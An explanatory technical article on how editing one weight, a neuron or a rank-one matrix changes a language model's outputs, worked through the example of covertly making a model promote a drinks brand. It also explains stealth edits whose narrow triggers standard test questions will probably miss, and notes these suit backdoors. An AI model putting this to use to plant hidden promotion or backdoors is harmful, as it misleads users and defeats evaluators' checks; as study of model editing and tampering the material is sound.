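# Small weight edits that change what a language model says, from single weights to built-in advertisements

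## Weights, neurons and learned associations in a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time. What it learned in training is stored in billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and afterwards they stay fixed, so the model uses the same weights for every answer. Someone with access to the weights can also change some of them directly, without retraining the whole model, and such a weight edit lasts until somebody reverses it. Researchers developed weight edits to correct outdated facts and to find out where a model stores facts, but an advertiser might also use them to make a model promote a product. Whether changing one or a few weights can do this, and whether someone could make that change to a model people rely on, depends largely on how a model gets from a prompt to a word and on who can write to the file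 that holds the weights.

### From a prompt to the next word

The example in this section is the unfinished sentence "The best drink to go with pizza is". A chat assistant usually receives a full question and begins a reply, but the computation is the same. The dimensions below are those of Llama 3 8B, which Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It is small by present standards and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, alter and redistribute its weights.

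Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000. The model looks up a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. That list is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer of the model reads and adds to. The idea of treating it as a shared channel comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who worked on the transformer, the standard design for language models. The stream does no processing itself. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a plain sum:

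$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is what that layer's attention part added, and $m^{(i)}$ is what its MLP added. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so each token's stream receives 64 additions. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. This is one reason a small change in an early layer can still affect the model's output.

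Attention moves information between tokens. The model predicts the word after "is" from the stream at "is", which starts with no information about pizza. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the steps in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. The layer computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each token up to and including the current one. It compares the query with every key, converts the results into proportions that add up to one, and adds the values together in those proportions. After a few layers, the stream at "is" can carry information amounting to "pizza", "drink" and "a recommendation comes next".

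The MLP then processes each token's stream separately. Most fact edits change the MLP's weights. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For example, "beer" might get 30 per cent, "cola" 20 and "water" 10. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A brand name may take several tokens, so an edit that favours a brand has to work across several of these rounds.

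### What one neuron adds

Each MLP in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons. A neuron is a hidden unit that becomes active on certain inputs and then adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. In older models one set of input weights decided how active it became. Many recent ones use two sets, one of which acts as a gate on the other, in a form called SwiGLU that goes back to *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give the contribution of a single gated neuron as

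$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\;(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\;w_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the token's residual stream after a rescaling step. The vectors $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ hold 4,096 weights each, and the dot products measure how closely the stream matches the two patterns. Swish, defined as $z/(1+e^{-z})$, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large negative ones to nearly zero. Multiplying the first two factors gives one number, the neuron's activation. The last factor, $w_{\text{out}}$, is the output vector: the fixed column of 4,096 weights that the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by the activation. The prompt determines how much of the vector goes in, and with which sign. It has no influence on the vector itself.

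Researchers can partly interpret an output vector by finding which tokens it favours. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) multiplied output vectors by the matrix that produces the final scores and ranked the vocabulary by the result. For one vector in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the top tokens were "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". A neuron with a vector like this would be a natural candidate for the pizza prompt. Most lists were less coherent. Graduate students who inspected 120 GPT-2 vectors connected 37 per cent of the top tokens to a concept, compared with 16 per cent for random vectors. Researchers still disagree about how interpretable neurons are, although Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in a recent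 model have one dominant role.

Someone editing a neuron cannot tell from its output vector alone whether it makes a word more or less likely, because that also depends on the sign of the activation. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the word "again". On 67.7 per cent of the tokens they recorded, the gate was positive and the other input negative, so the activation was negative and the neuron made "again" less likely. It made the word more likely in a recognisable way, for instance after "once", only under a sign combination that occurred about 17 per cent of the time. Enlarging the output vector would strengthen both effects.

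A learned association is a link, acquired in training, by which one concept makes another more likely in the output. A pattern in the residual stream (here, pizza together with a request for a drink) activates some neurons, and their output vectors raise the scores of certain tokens. Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 2.7. Because the steps from output vector to score are mostly additions and multiplications, one can estimate roughly how much an edit will change a score before making it.

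Some associations involve many more weights than others. The simplest need no neurons. Elhage and colleagues observe that the direct path from a token's starting list to the final scores is enough to make "Obama" likely after "Barack". More complex associations are chains of steps. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and found small sets of neurons that carried single steps. Changing the activity of those sets changed the answer. A model probably already associates a well-known drinks brand with pizza to some extent from ordinary training text, so a promotional edit might only need to strengthen that association.

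### How large an edit is

The table gives the number of stored weights that different edits can change in Llama 3 8B, taking the model's size as 8 billion.

| Edit | Weights changed | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Single-weight edit | 1 | one in 8 billion |
| One neuron's output vector | 4,096 | about one in 2 million |
| Output vectors of 200 neurons in various layers | 819,200 | 0.01% |
| Rank-one edit to one MLP output matrix | up to 58,720,256 | 0.7% |
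| Full fine-tuning | up to about 8 billion | up to 100% |

The figure of 200 neurons is based on Arora and colleagues' finding that about that many accounted almost completely for how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. This suggests that editing a sparse set of neurons spread across layers is reasonable to try, though it does not prove that editing 200 would be enough to install a new behaviour.

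A rank-one edit can change every weight in a matrix, but it counts as small because few numbers are needed to specify it. An MLP output matrix holds the output vectors of all the neurons in its layer side by side. A rank-one edit is defined by one input pattern (14,336 numbers) and one output direction (4,096 numbers), and it changes each weight by the product of one number from the pattern and one from the direction. So 18,432 numbers describe the whole edit, even when it changes all 58.7 million weights. Rewriting one neuron's output vector is a special case in which the input pattern consists of that neuron alone. "Small" can therefore refer to how many weights change or to how many numbers specify the change. The size of each change matters too, since a large change to one weight may disturb a model more than tiny changes to a million.

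A single-weight edit is the extreme case, and it may not be precise. Changing one entry of a neuron's output vector changes the value at one of the 4,096 positions in the residual stream whenever the neuron is active. These positions have no fixed meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole stream along with every matrix that touches it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Changing one position will therefore usually change the scores of many unrelated tokens at once, raising some and lowering others.

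### Prompts, steering and fine-tuning

Editing weights is one way to make a model recommend a brand, but for most businesses it would not be the easiest. A company that runs a chatbot can instead write the recommendation into the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It can also use activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activations while it runs, or fine-tune the model by continuing its training on chosen examples.

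| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text the model receives | As long as the operator keeps sending it | The application that calls the model |
| Activation steering | Activations during a run | As long as the steering code is running | The software that runs the model |
| Weight edit | Selected stored weights | Until someone restores them | The weight file |
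| Fine-tuning | Many or all weights, through training | Until someone restores or retrains them | The weight file, or a provider's fine-tuning service |

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinctions and counts easy reversal among the main advantages of prompts and steering, since switching them off restores the original model. A weight edit can't be switched off in this way. Restoring a saved copy of the original file undoes it easily, but without a copy it can be hard to undo.

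The boundaries in the table are not strict. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns a steering direction into rank-one weight edits, and *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) gives a theory connecting prompts to both steering vectors and matrix edits. An operator could therefore test a behaviour with a prompt or a steering vector and later store it in the weights.

Once stored, the change may outlast further training. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary data. On average, fine-tuning reversed only 0.4 per cent of the edit's change to the weights. The effect on behaviour was less durable. An edit that shortened answers kept most of its effect on average, but under one training method two of the five models returned most or all of the way to their old answer length. They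 did so by other routes through the network, with the edit still in place. A user who fine-tunes a tampered model and sees normal answers therefore cannot conclude that the tampering is gone.

The methods differ most in the access they require. Anyone can download an open-weight model and edit it, but getting other people to use the edited copy is the difficult part. A closed model's weights stay on the provider's servers, so only the provider or an intruder can edit them directly. Customers can write prompts and, if the provider sells fine-tuning, fine-tune their own version.

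### Three measures of an edit

An edit that makes a model name a brand in every sentence has succeeded in one sense but damaged the model, so researchers score edits on three measures. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) calls them reliability, generalizability and locality, though some researchers use other names. An example that illustrates all three comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited a version of GPT-2 to make the false claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine.

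Efficacy measures whether the edit works on its target prompt. The edited model should complete "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine".

An edit generalises if it also works on rewordings. Meng and colleagues edited a model with their rank-one method and gave it an opening about a favourite scientist named Pierre Curie. The model continued that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, while a version edited by a constrained form of fine-tuning went back to radium.

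Specificity measures whether unrelated answers stay the same after an edit. The model placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy both before and after the rank-one edit, but two competing methods moved him into medicine along with Curie. An edit can have high efficacy and still cause this kind of damage. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, GPT-J, on single false facts, efficacy reached 100 per cent, but the model got nearly 90 per cent of the prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong.

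Of the three, specificity is the hardest to measure. Many tests compare the edited model's answers with a fixed answer key. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, gave an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 questions from a standard benchmark. Its answers agreed with the key only about a third of the time, and even those answers matched the key's exact wording in only 0.5 per cent of cases. A bad score on such a test may therefore be unrelated to the edit. Another common test checks only whether the model still prefers the old answer to the new one, so it can miss considerable changes in the model's output. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's whole range of output probabilities before and after the edit.

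Their objection matters more for advertising than for facts. The formula in *MetaKE* (2026), a paper on a newer editing method, counts an unrelated prompt as unharmed if the model's top answer is the same as before. Suppose an edit for the pizza prompt also raises a brand's probability from 2 to 25 per cent on a question about what to drink with a burger, while "water" stays first at 30. The formula would still count the burger prompt as unharmed. But programs often pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, in which case about one customer in four would see the brand. This is successful generalisation if the person who made the edit wanted to promote the drink in general, but a failure of specificity if they wanted to promote it only with pizza.

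## What the arithmetic allows a small edit to do

Simple algebra gives the exact effect of a weight edit within the edited layer, including how much an edit made for the pizza prompt also changes the layer's output for the burger prompt. The effect on later layers is harder to predict.

### One changed weight

An MLP's output is its output matrix $W$ multiplied by $k$, the list of its neurons' activations. The number that the MLP adds to coordinate $i$ of the residual stream (one of 4,096 positions in Llama 3 8B) is therefore

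$$m_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,k_j$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to coordinate $i$. Adding $d$ to that weight adds $d\,k_j$ to $m_i$ and leaves the rest of the layer's output as it was.

If neuron $j$ has an activation of 2 on the pizza prompt, raising the weight by 1.5 raises the coordinate by 3. Suppose a toy model in which a brand's score equals this coordinate, no other token's score depends on it, and nothing rescales the stream before the model computes the scores. The brand's score then also rises by 3, which multiplies its odds by $e^3$, or about 20. A brand that had a probability of 1 per cent (odds of 1 to 99) now has about 17 per cent, so changing one weight is enough to make an advertisement here.

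Real models can't reserve a coordinate for every token. Llama 3 8B has about 128,000 tokens and only 4,096 coordinates, so each score depends on many coordinates that other tokens also use. In a second toy model, every token's score depends on all 4,096 coordinates. Each token has a readout vector of length 1 whose entries are either 1/64 or −1/64, with random signs, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the stream. The same edit now adds 3/64, or about 0.05, to the brand's score, which is negligible.

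Making the edit 64 times larger restores the brand's rise of 3, but about half of the other tokens also rise by 3 and the other half fall by 3. The brand's probability therefore only doubles, to 2 per cent, and no larger change to that weight would raise it further. Changing the neuron's whole output vector works much better. Adding 1.5 times the brand's readout vector to it changes each of the 4,096 weights by only about 0.023, but the contributions add up to 3 for the brand. For any other token, they have mixed signs and nearly cancel.

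| Edit | Brand's readout vector | Change in brand's score | Typical change for other tokens | Brand's probability (was 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, by 1.5 | One coordinate | +3 | 0 | 17% |
| One weight, by 1.5 | Spread over 4,096 | +0.05 | ±0.05 | 1.05% |
| One weight, by 96 | Spread over 4,096 | +3 | ±3 | 2% |
| 4,096 weights, by 0.023 each | Spread over 4,096 | +3 | ±0.05 | 17% |

The main weakness of a single-weight edit is therefore poor specificity. Changing the weight by a larger amount can make the effect strong enough, but not specific to the brand.

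Changing a single weight on the input side of a neuron, by contrast, moves all 4,096 coordinates of the stream together. In a gated neuron, adding $d$ to one entry of $w_{\text{in}}$ changes the activation by $\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,d\,x_i$, where $x_i$ is the value of the stream at that coordinate after rescaling. The neuron then adds that much more of its whole output vector, whose direction the edit doesn't change. If that vector already favours the brand, one input weight could strengthen the effect precisely, but it couldn't create a link to a brand that no neuron promotes.

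The number of weights an edit changes also depends on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the stream and its matrices together leaves the output the same. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, shows that this holds exactly even with the rescaling step that most recent models use. A suitable rotation would align the brand's readout vector with a single coordinate, so the edit to 4,096 weights would become an edit to one. The first and last rows of the table can therefore describe the same edit to the same model in different coordinates.

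An editor still has to work with the coordinates in the file, and these are not quite arbitrary after training. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes some axes whose statistics differ systematically from the rest. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites one explanation, that the common training algorithm Adam does not treat all directions alike. A few coordinates also hold unusually large values. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that removing these outliers noticeably reduces a model's performance. Changing a single weight that feeds one of them could therefore have a large effect, though it would probably cause broad damage.

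### The rank-one edit and its leakage

A rank-one edit lets the editor choose both the direction of the change and the pattern of activations that brings it about. Meng and colleagues use the formula

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\mathsf T}}{k^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k}$$

$W$ is the old output matrix and $W'$ the new one. The key $k$ is the list of neuron activations that should trigger the change; for a fact, it is an average over several texts that end with the subject's name. The value $v$ is the output the layer should give for that key. $C$ measures how strongly neurons are active together in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. It equals $KK^{\mathsf T}$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys from that sample.

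Multiplying the new matrix by the key shows that the edit does what it should:

$$W'k = Wk + (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k}{k^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k} = v$$

Many other matrices would also turn $k$ into $v$. Meng and colleagues wanted the one that best preserves what the layer already stores. They assume that training made $W$ the best least-squares fit from the old keys $K$ to their values $V$, so $WC = VK^{\mathsf T}$. Minimising the same error under the new condition $W'k = v$ gives $W'C = VK^{\mathsf T} + \Lambda k^{\mathsf T}$, where $\Lambda$ is an unknown vector. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k^{\mathsf T}$, and if $C$ has an inverse, then $W' = W + \Lambda(C^{-1}k)^{\mathsf T}$. The condition $W'k = v$ then determines $\Lambda$. Even if the assumption about training is false, the same formula minimises the total squared change in the layer's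 outputs on the sample text.

The algebra guarantees that the layer outputs $v$, but not that a $v$ exists that makes the model name the brand. Meng and colleagues use gradient descent, which improves $v$ in small steps, to search for one. The search nearly always succeeded in their tests on false facts.

The formula also gives the effect on any other input. For a second key $k_2$, the layer's output changes by

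$$(W' - W)k_2 = \frac{k^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k_2}{k^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k}\,(v - Wk)$$

The fraction, called the leakage, is the share of the intended change that the second input receives. In a layer with two neurons, for example, the pizza prompt might have the key $(1, 0)$ and the burger prompt $(0.6, 0.8)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, meaning the two neurons are equally active and uncorrelated in ordinary text, the leakage is 0.6. An edit that adds 3 to the brand's score on the pizza prompt then adds 1.8 on the burger prompt, which raises a probability of 1 per cent to nearly 6 per cent.

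$C$ can reduce this leakage considerably. Suppose the burger pattern is much more common in the sample text, so that $C$ is the identity plus $9\,k_2k_2^{\mathsf T}$. The leakage then falls from 60 to about 9 per cent, because the formula reduces the edit's effect on patterns that occur often. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tested replacing $C^{-1}$ with the identity in a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. The edit still brought the target word up to fifth place, but promoted it seventy times as far everywhere else as the edit with $C^{-1}$ did.

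Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived the same fraction in *Knowledge in Superposition* and showed that it is zero only if two keys are perpendicular after whitening, a transformation that evens out the correlations in $C$. They computed it for pairs of facts in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and found overlap in every layer. Most pairs had values close to zero, a few had much larger ones, and facts were further apart in bigger models. A typical edit should therefore leave most unrelated prompts nearly untouched but strongly affect a small number, which a test on a few random questions could easily miss. Leakage also adds up over repeated edits, so separate edits to advertise pizza, burgers and pasta would all leak into every other food prompt.

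The same rule is simpler for an edit to one neuron's output vector, where the leakage is the neuron's activation on the other prompt divided by its activation on the target prompt. If the neuron in the earlier example has an activation of 2 for pizza and 1.2 for burgers, the leakage is again 60 per cent. If its activation on another prompt is negative, the edit makes the brand less likely there.

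### Subtracting a direction

An editor can suppress a brand by reducing the part of the residual stream that lies along the brand's direction. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes two common ways of using such a direction while a model runs. Activation addition adds or subtracts a fixed amount of the direction, while directional ablation removes whatever amount is present.

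Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 and $r$ the stream. Then $u^{\mathsf T}r$ measures how far the stream points along $u$. Subtracting $3u$ from $r$ lowers this value by 3 on every prompt. If the value was 3 on the pizza prompt, it becomes 0, but on a prompt where it was 0, it becomes −3. Ablation replaces $r$ with $r - (u^{\mathsf T}r)u$, which makes the value 0 on every prompt.

The same operation can become a permanent edit to a matrix that writes to the stream:

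$$W' = W - u\,(u^{\mathsf T}W)$$

Because $u^{\mathsf T}u = 1$, the product $u^{\mathsf T}W'$ is zero, so the matrix can no longer write anything along $u$. If $u = (1, 0)$ and the old output was $(3, 2)$, the new output is $(0, 2)$. This is another rank-one edit, with $u$ as its output direction and $u^{\mathsf T}W$ as its input pattern. One edit is not enough, because any other layer could write the direction back. In Llama 3 8B, complete removal takes 65 such edits, one for each of the 32 attention output matrices, one for each of the 32 MLP output matrices, and one for the table of starting lists. Together they change a very large number of weights, but the original file and the 4,096 numbers of $u$ are enough to specify the change.

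Removing the direction suppresses the brand's name, but the algebra doesn't show that it erases anything, and the model can still produce the word. If $u$ is the brand's readout vector, the edit sets the brand's score to zero on every prompt, which still leaves the brand a nonzero probability. On prompts where the score used to be −4, the edit makes the brand more likely. The edit also affects related words. Wherever it lowers the brand's score by 3 points, it lowers the score of a rival whose readout vector has a dot product of 0.6 with $u$ by 1.8 points. Facts about the brand that the model represents in other directions stay in place, so the model may still be able to describe the product without naming it.

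### Weight edits as steering that depends on context

In effect, a weight edit also adds a vector to the model's activations, as activation steering does. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both into one formula. The change in a layer's output is

$$\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\,h + m_2\,\Delta b$$

where $h$ is the layer's input, $b$ is a bias (a constant that some layers add to every output), and $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of each change. An ordinary steering vector is a change to the bias, so it is the same for every input. A weight edit multiplies the input, so its effect varies with the prompt.

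The rank-one edit always steers in the direction $v - Wk$, with a strength set by the leakage fraction. In the two-neuron example, it steers at full strength on the pizza prompt and at 60 per cent on the burger prompt. A program that computed this fraction at every token and added the corresponding vector to the original MLP's output would produce the same answers as the edited model, because all later layers would receive the same numbers. This equivalence is exact for any edit to an MLP's output matrix.

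Going from steering to weights is harder. For one input $y$ and one desired vector $\delta$, *Transmuting prompts into weights* gives the matrix $\delta y^{\mathsf T}/\lVert y\rVert^2$, which adds exactly $\delta$ on that input. With many inputs and a different vector for each, a single matrix generally can't match them all, and the paper derives the best compromise in the least-squares sense:

$$M = \Big(\sum_i \delta_i y_i^{\mathsf T}\Big)\Big(\sum_i y_i y_i^{\mathsf T}\Big)^{-1}$$

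If every $\delta_i$ is the same vector, as in ordinary steering, $M$ is a rank-one matrix. It imitates the steering well if some fixed vector has nearly the same nonzero dot product with every input. Oskin found such a vector in the GPT-2-sized model. An operator who has tested a promotional steering vector could therefore often store a close approximation of it in the weights, even in models such as Llama that have no bias terms.

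Edits to a neuron's input weights match steering only approximately, because the activation function is nonlinear. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared small changes to an MLP's input with small changes to its weights. To first order, the two had the same form except for the term for the output matrix, which steering at the MLP's input can't reproduce. Steering after the layer can supply that term. But the paper found that if this steering is a linear transformation of the residual stream, it still isn't equivalent to changing the output matrix. The transformation acts on the incoming stream and the MLP's output together, while the weight change doesn't affect the incoming stream, so each method can do things the other can't.

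Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, converted weight changes into steering vectors. The exact vector depends on the input, so they averaged it over a set of examples. Averaging introduces one error, and treating a curved response as a straight line introduces another. Their bound on the second error grows with the square of the edit's strength if the curvature stays the same, so doubling the strength can make that error four times as large.

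### A bound on false activation

An edit for one prompt is more precise, and harder to notice, if it stays inactive on all others. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on how often such an edit activates by mistake. The edit turns one neuron into a detector for a single prompt, the trigger. Because the model has a rescaling step, the researchers can represent each prompt as a point on a sphere of radius 1. The detector activates if a prompt's point is close enough to the trigger's. In the simplest version, the dot product of the two points must be at least $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is a small threshold.

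The limit depends on the intrinsic dimension of the model's features, which measures how well separated the points of different prompts are. For two prompts drawn independently from the same source, with points $x$ and $y$, they define it as

$$n(\delta) = -1 - \log_2 P\big(\langle x - y,\, y\rangle \ge \delta\big)$$

and the theorem is

$$P(\text{false activation}) \le 2^{-\frac12\left(1 + n(2\theta(\theta-2))\right)}$$

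Substituting the definition into the theorem simplifies it to the claim that the chance of a false activation is at most the square root of the chance that two random prompts lie close together. If two random prompts both activate the detector, both are near the trigger, so they must be near each other. The chance that both activate it is the square of the chance that one does, and it can't exceed the chance that two random prompts are that close. Sutton and colleagues used $\theta = 0.005$ in their experiments. Two prompts that both activate the detector then each have a dot product of at least 0.995 with the trigger, so their dot product with each other is at least about 0.98.

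With an intrinsic dimension of 20, the limit is about one false activation in 1,400 prompts; with 40, it is about one in 1.5 million. Sutton and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension was low in early layers and highest around the middle of the models, so middle layers should allow the most selective edits. A high intrinsic dimension makes a model easier to correct precisely, but also easier to tamper with unnoticed. A companion theorem shows that if the editor draws a trigger at random from possibilities with a high intrinsic dimension, any fixed test prompt is very unlikely to activate the edit. A tester with a standard list of questions will therefore probably miss it.

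The theorem assumes a linear detector, a threshold of at least zero, a trigger fixed in advance and test prompts drawn from a fixed source. The last assumption is restrictive in practice. Sutton and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, but users of a restaurant's chatbot would ask about pizza far more often, and their questions would lie much closer together. A sample of 20,000 also can't establish a false-activation rate much below one in 10,000, however well separated its points are. Llama models lack the bias that would set the threshold exactly, so for them the result relies on a further approximation.

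The theorem covers only the detector, not whether the edit works. A separate search has to find an output vector that makes the model produce the desired text. A very narrow detector is a poor fit for most advertising, because it may miss a reworded question about pizza. It suits a backdoor better, because the person who made the edit controls the wording of the trigger.

### Normalisation and later layers

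The toy advertisement left out normalisation, the step that rescales the stream before the model computes scores. Most recent models divide the stream by the root mean square of its entries. If that value is 4 at the end of the model, the brand's 3 points shrink to 0.75, and its probability rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent instead of 17 per cent. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* reports that the stream's length grows exponentially from layer to layer in several models, so a vector that is large relative to the stream in an early layer may be small relative to it at the end.

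The edit can change the scale as well. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for a change that only the final normalisation acts on:

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta$$

$S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the edit, and $\Delta$ is the effect the edit would have if the scale stayed fixed. An edit that lengthens the stream makes $S'$ larger than $S$ and shrinks all existing scores towards zero. Calculating this for a given prompt requires running the model on it first.

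Layers after the edit are a bigger source of uncertainty, because they take the altered stream as input and their outputs change with it. Oskin found that a vector written before the second layer of the GPT-2-sized model kept only about a tenth of its direction by the end, compared with up to eight tenths for one written in the last third. The final score is also a small difference between large opposing contributions. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted word were typically seven times as large as the net result, so a small change in them could cancel a fairly strong edit.

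Some of the network's response counteracts the edit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers and found that another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers tend to push down the leading token, which would work against a brand name that an edit had just put in the lead. Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, and found that compensation was usually incomplete but varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the effect of the removal. They attributed perhaps 30 per cent of the compensation to normalisation and doubted that the rest had a single explanation.

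In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that what looks like repair is opposition that was already present in the unmodified model and weakens when the signal does. In each of four models of 7 to 9 billion weights that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations by measured amounts between their values on matching true and false statements, and recorded how 81 later components responded. The response was close to linear in 68 of them, of which 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the effect they examined, although this is hard to compare with Rushing and Nanda's figure, which comes from whole attention heads on general text.

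If brand signals behave the same way, one could measure the compensation and include it in the calculation. Counterweights that together cancel half of any change would reduce the toy advertisement's 3 points to 1.5, and its probability from 17 to about 4 per cent. Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the strength of a response from the weights alone, but not whether it would oppose or reinforce the signal. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on a task that involves identifying who receives something in a sentence. Seven of the ten attention heads they could reach followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal. Neither task involves promoting a brand, though, and for the true-or-false verdicts the straight line held only within the neurons' normal range of activations.

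The simple arithmetic stops being accurate for large edits. Xu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of steering vectors and weight edits in two models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The log-odds of the promoted concept at first rose in proportion to the strength, as the arithmetic predicts, but then flattened. Meanwhile, the models became less likely to answer the request coherently. Xu and colleagues attribute this to activations moving outside the region that training prepared the later layers to handle. The formulas for a single layer don't show where that region ends, so an editor has to find the usable strength by testing each model.

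## Experiments that change one weight or one neuron

### Zeroing one weight

In 2024, researchers at Apple reported that setting a single weight to zero could make a language model write gibberish. They called such weights super weights and found them by looking for spikes in the model's activations. The result is consistent with the outlier coordinates found in many residual streams. If most prompts depend on such a coordinate, a weight that feeds it can affect almost everything the model writes.

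An independent researcher later repeated the experiment on OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Its super weight is in the MLP output matrix of an early layer. Setting this weight to zero raised the model's perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, expressed roughly as the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among. Given the opening "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the damaged model continued with "the ocean" and then repeated itself.

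Not every model has an obvious super weight. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports a catastrophic loss of performance in all five models tested at positions listed by the Apple team, but searching for unusually large weights did not reliably find super weights in other model families. Attempts to train the super weights of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B directly, and to train the weights around them, failed, which shows that a weight can be essential to a model without being useful to train.

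The researcher who damaged OLMo-1B by zeroing one weight then tried to repair it without restoring that weight. The repair changed only one row of the matrix. This row holds the weights from every neuron in the layer to a single coordinate of the residual stream. The researcher trained the corrections for 400 steps on a laptop so that the patched model would imitate the undamaged one. Zeroing the weight had raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, from 2.86 to 7.97. The patch lowered it to 3.23, reversing about 93 per cent of the increase. Perplexity was still 25, about 45 per cent higher than in the original model.

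The patch was nearly three times as large as the original row, pointed in a mostly different direction, and spread the correction over tens of entries instead of just restoring the old value. Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model considerably worse. This was a short test on one small model, but it suggests that a group of other weights can largely take over a super weight's function.

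### Why breaking a model is easier than directing it

Almost every possible output is wrong, so an edit that disturbs something most prompts depend on will usually break a model. The person making the edit doesn't choose what the broken model writes. In OLMo-1B, the damage was greatest on terms such as "American lobster", "North Sea" and "crab", and the researcher tentatively suggested that the super weight mattered for marine subjects. Even if that is correct, the researcher discovered the subject only after making the edit.

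An advertisement has to raise one name above about 128,000 other tokens, preferably only on suitable prompts. Someone editing a single weight can choose only which weight to change and its new value. Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion weights. If each is stored in 16 bits, it can take 65,536 values, which gives about 520 trillion possible single-weight edits. There are about 2,100 trillion possible three-token sequences. If the program always picks the most likely token, each edit produces one continuation of a given prompt, so single-weight edits can produce at most a quarter of all three-token slogans on that prompt.

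This is an upper limit, and the true number of reachable slogans must be far smaller, since most single-weight edits either have no noticeable effect or damage the model's output in general. A familiar brand that the model already links with pizza is a much easier target than an arbitrary slogan.

### Single weights with a readable function

A single-weight edit can be precise only if the weight matters for a narrow range of text. In 2026, researchers tested how common such weights are. They used a language model to write a short description of the inputs on which removing a given weight changes the predictions. They counted the weight as interpretable only if the description also held on new text. The researchers compared two dense transformers, the ordinary kind, with two sparse ones, in which most weights are zero. In the sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent of the weights had a single short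 description that passed this test. The share was lower in the dense models, and the gap widened when the researchers discarded unreliable descriptions.

This kind of description shows which weights could be deleted with only a narrow effect. It is less useful for adding a new association, because a weight that matters only for one subject may have no connection to the desired word.

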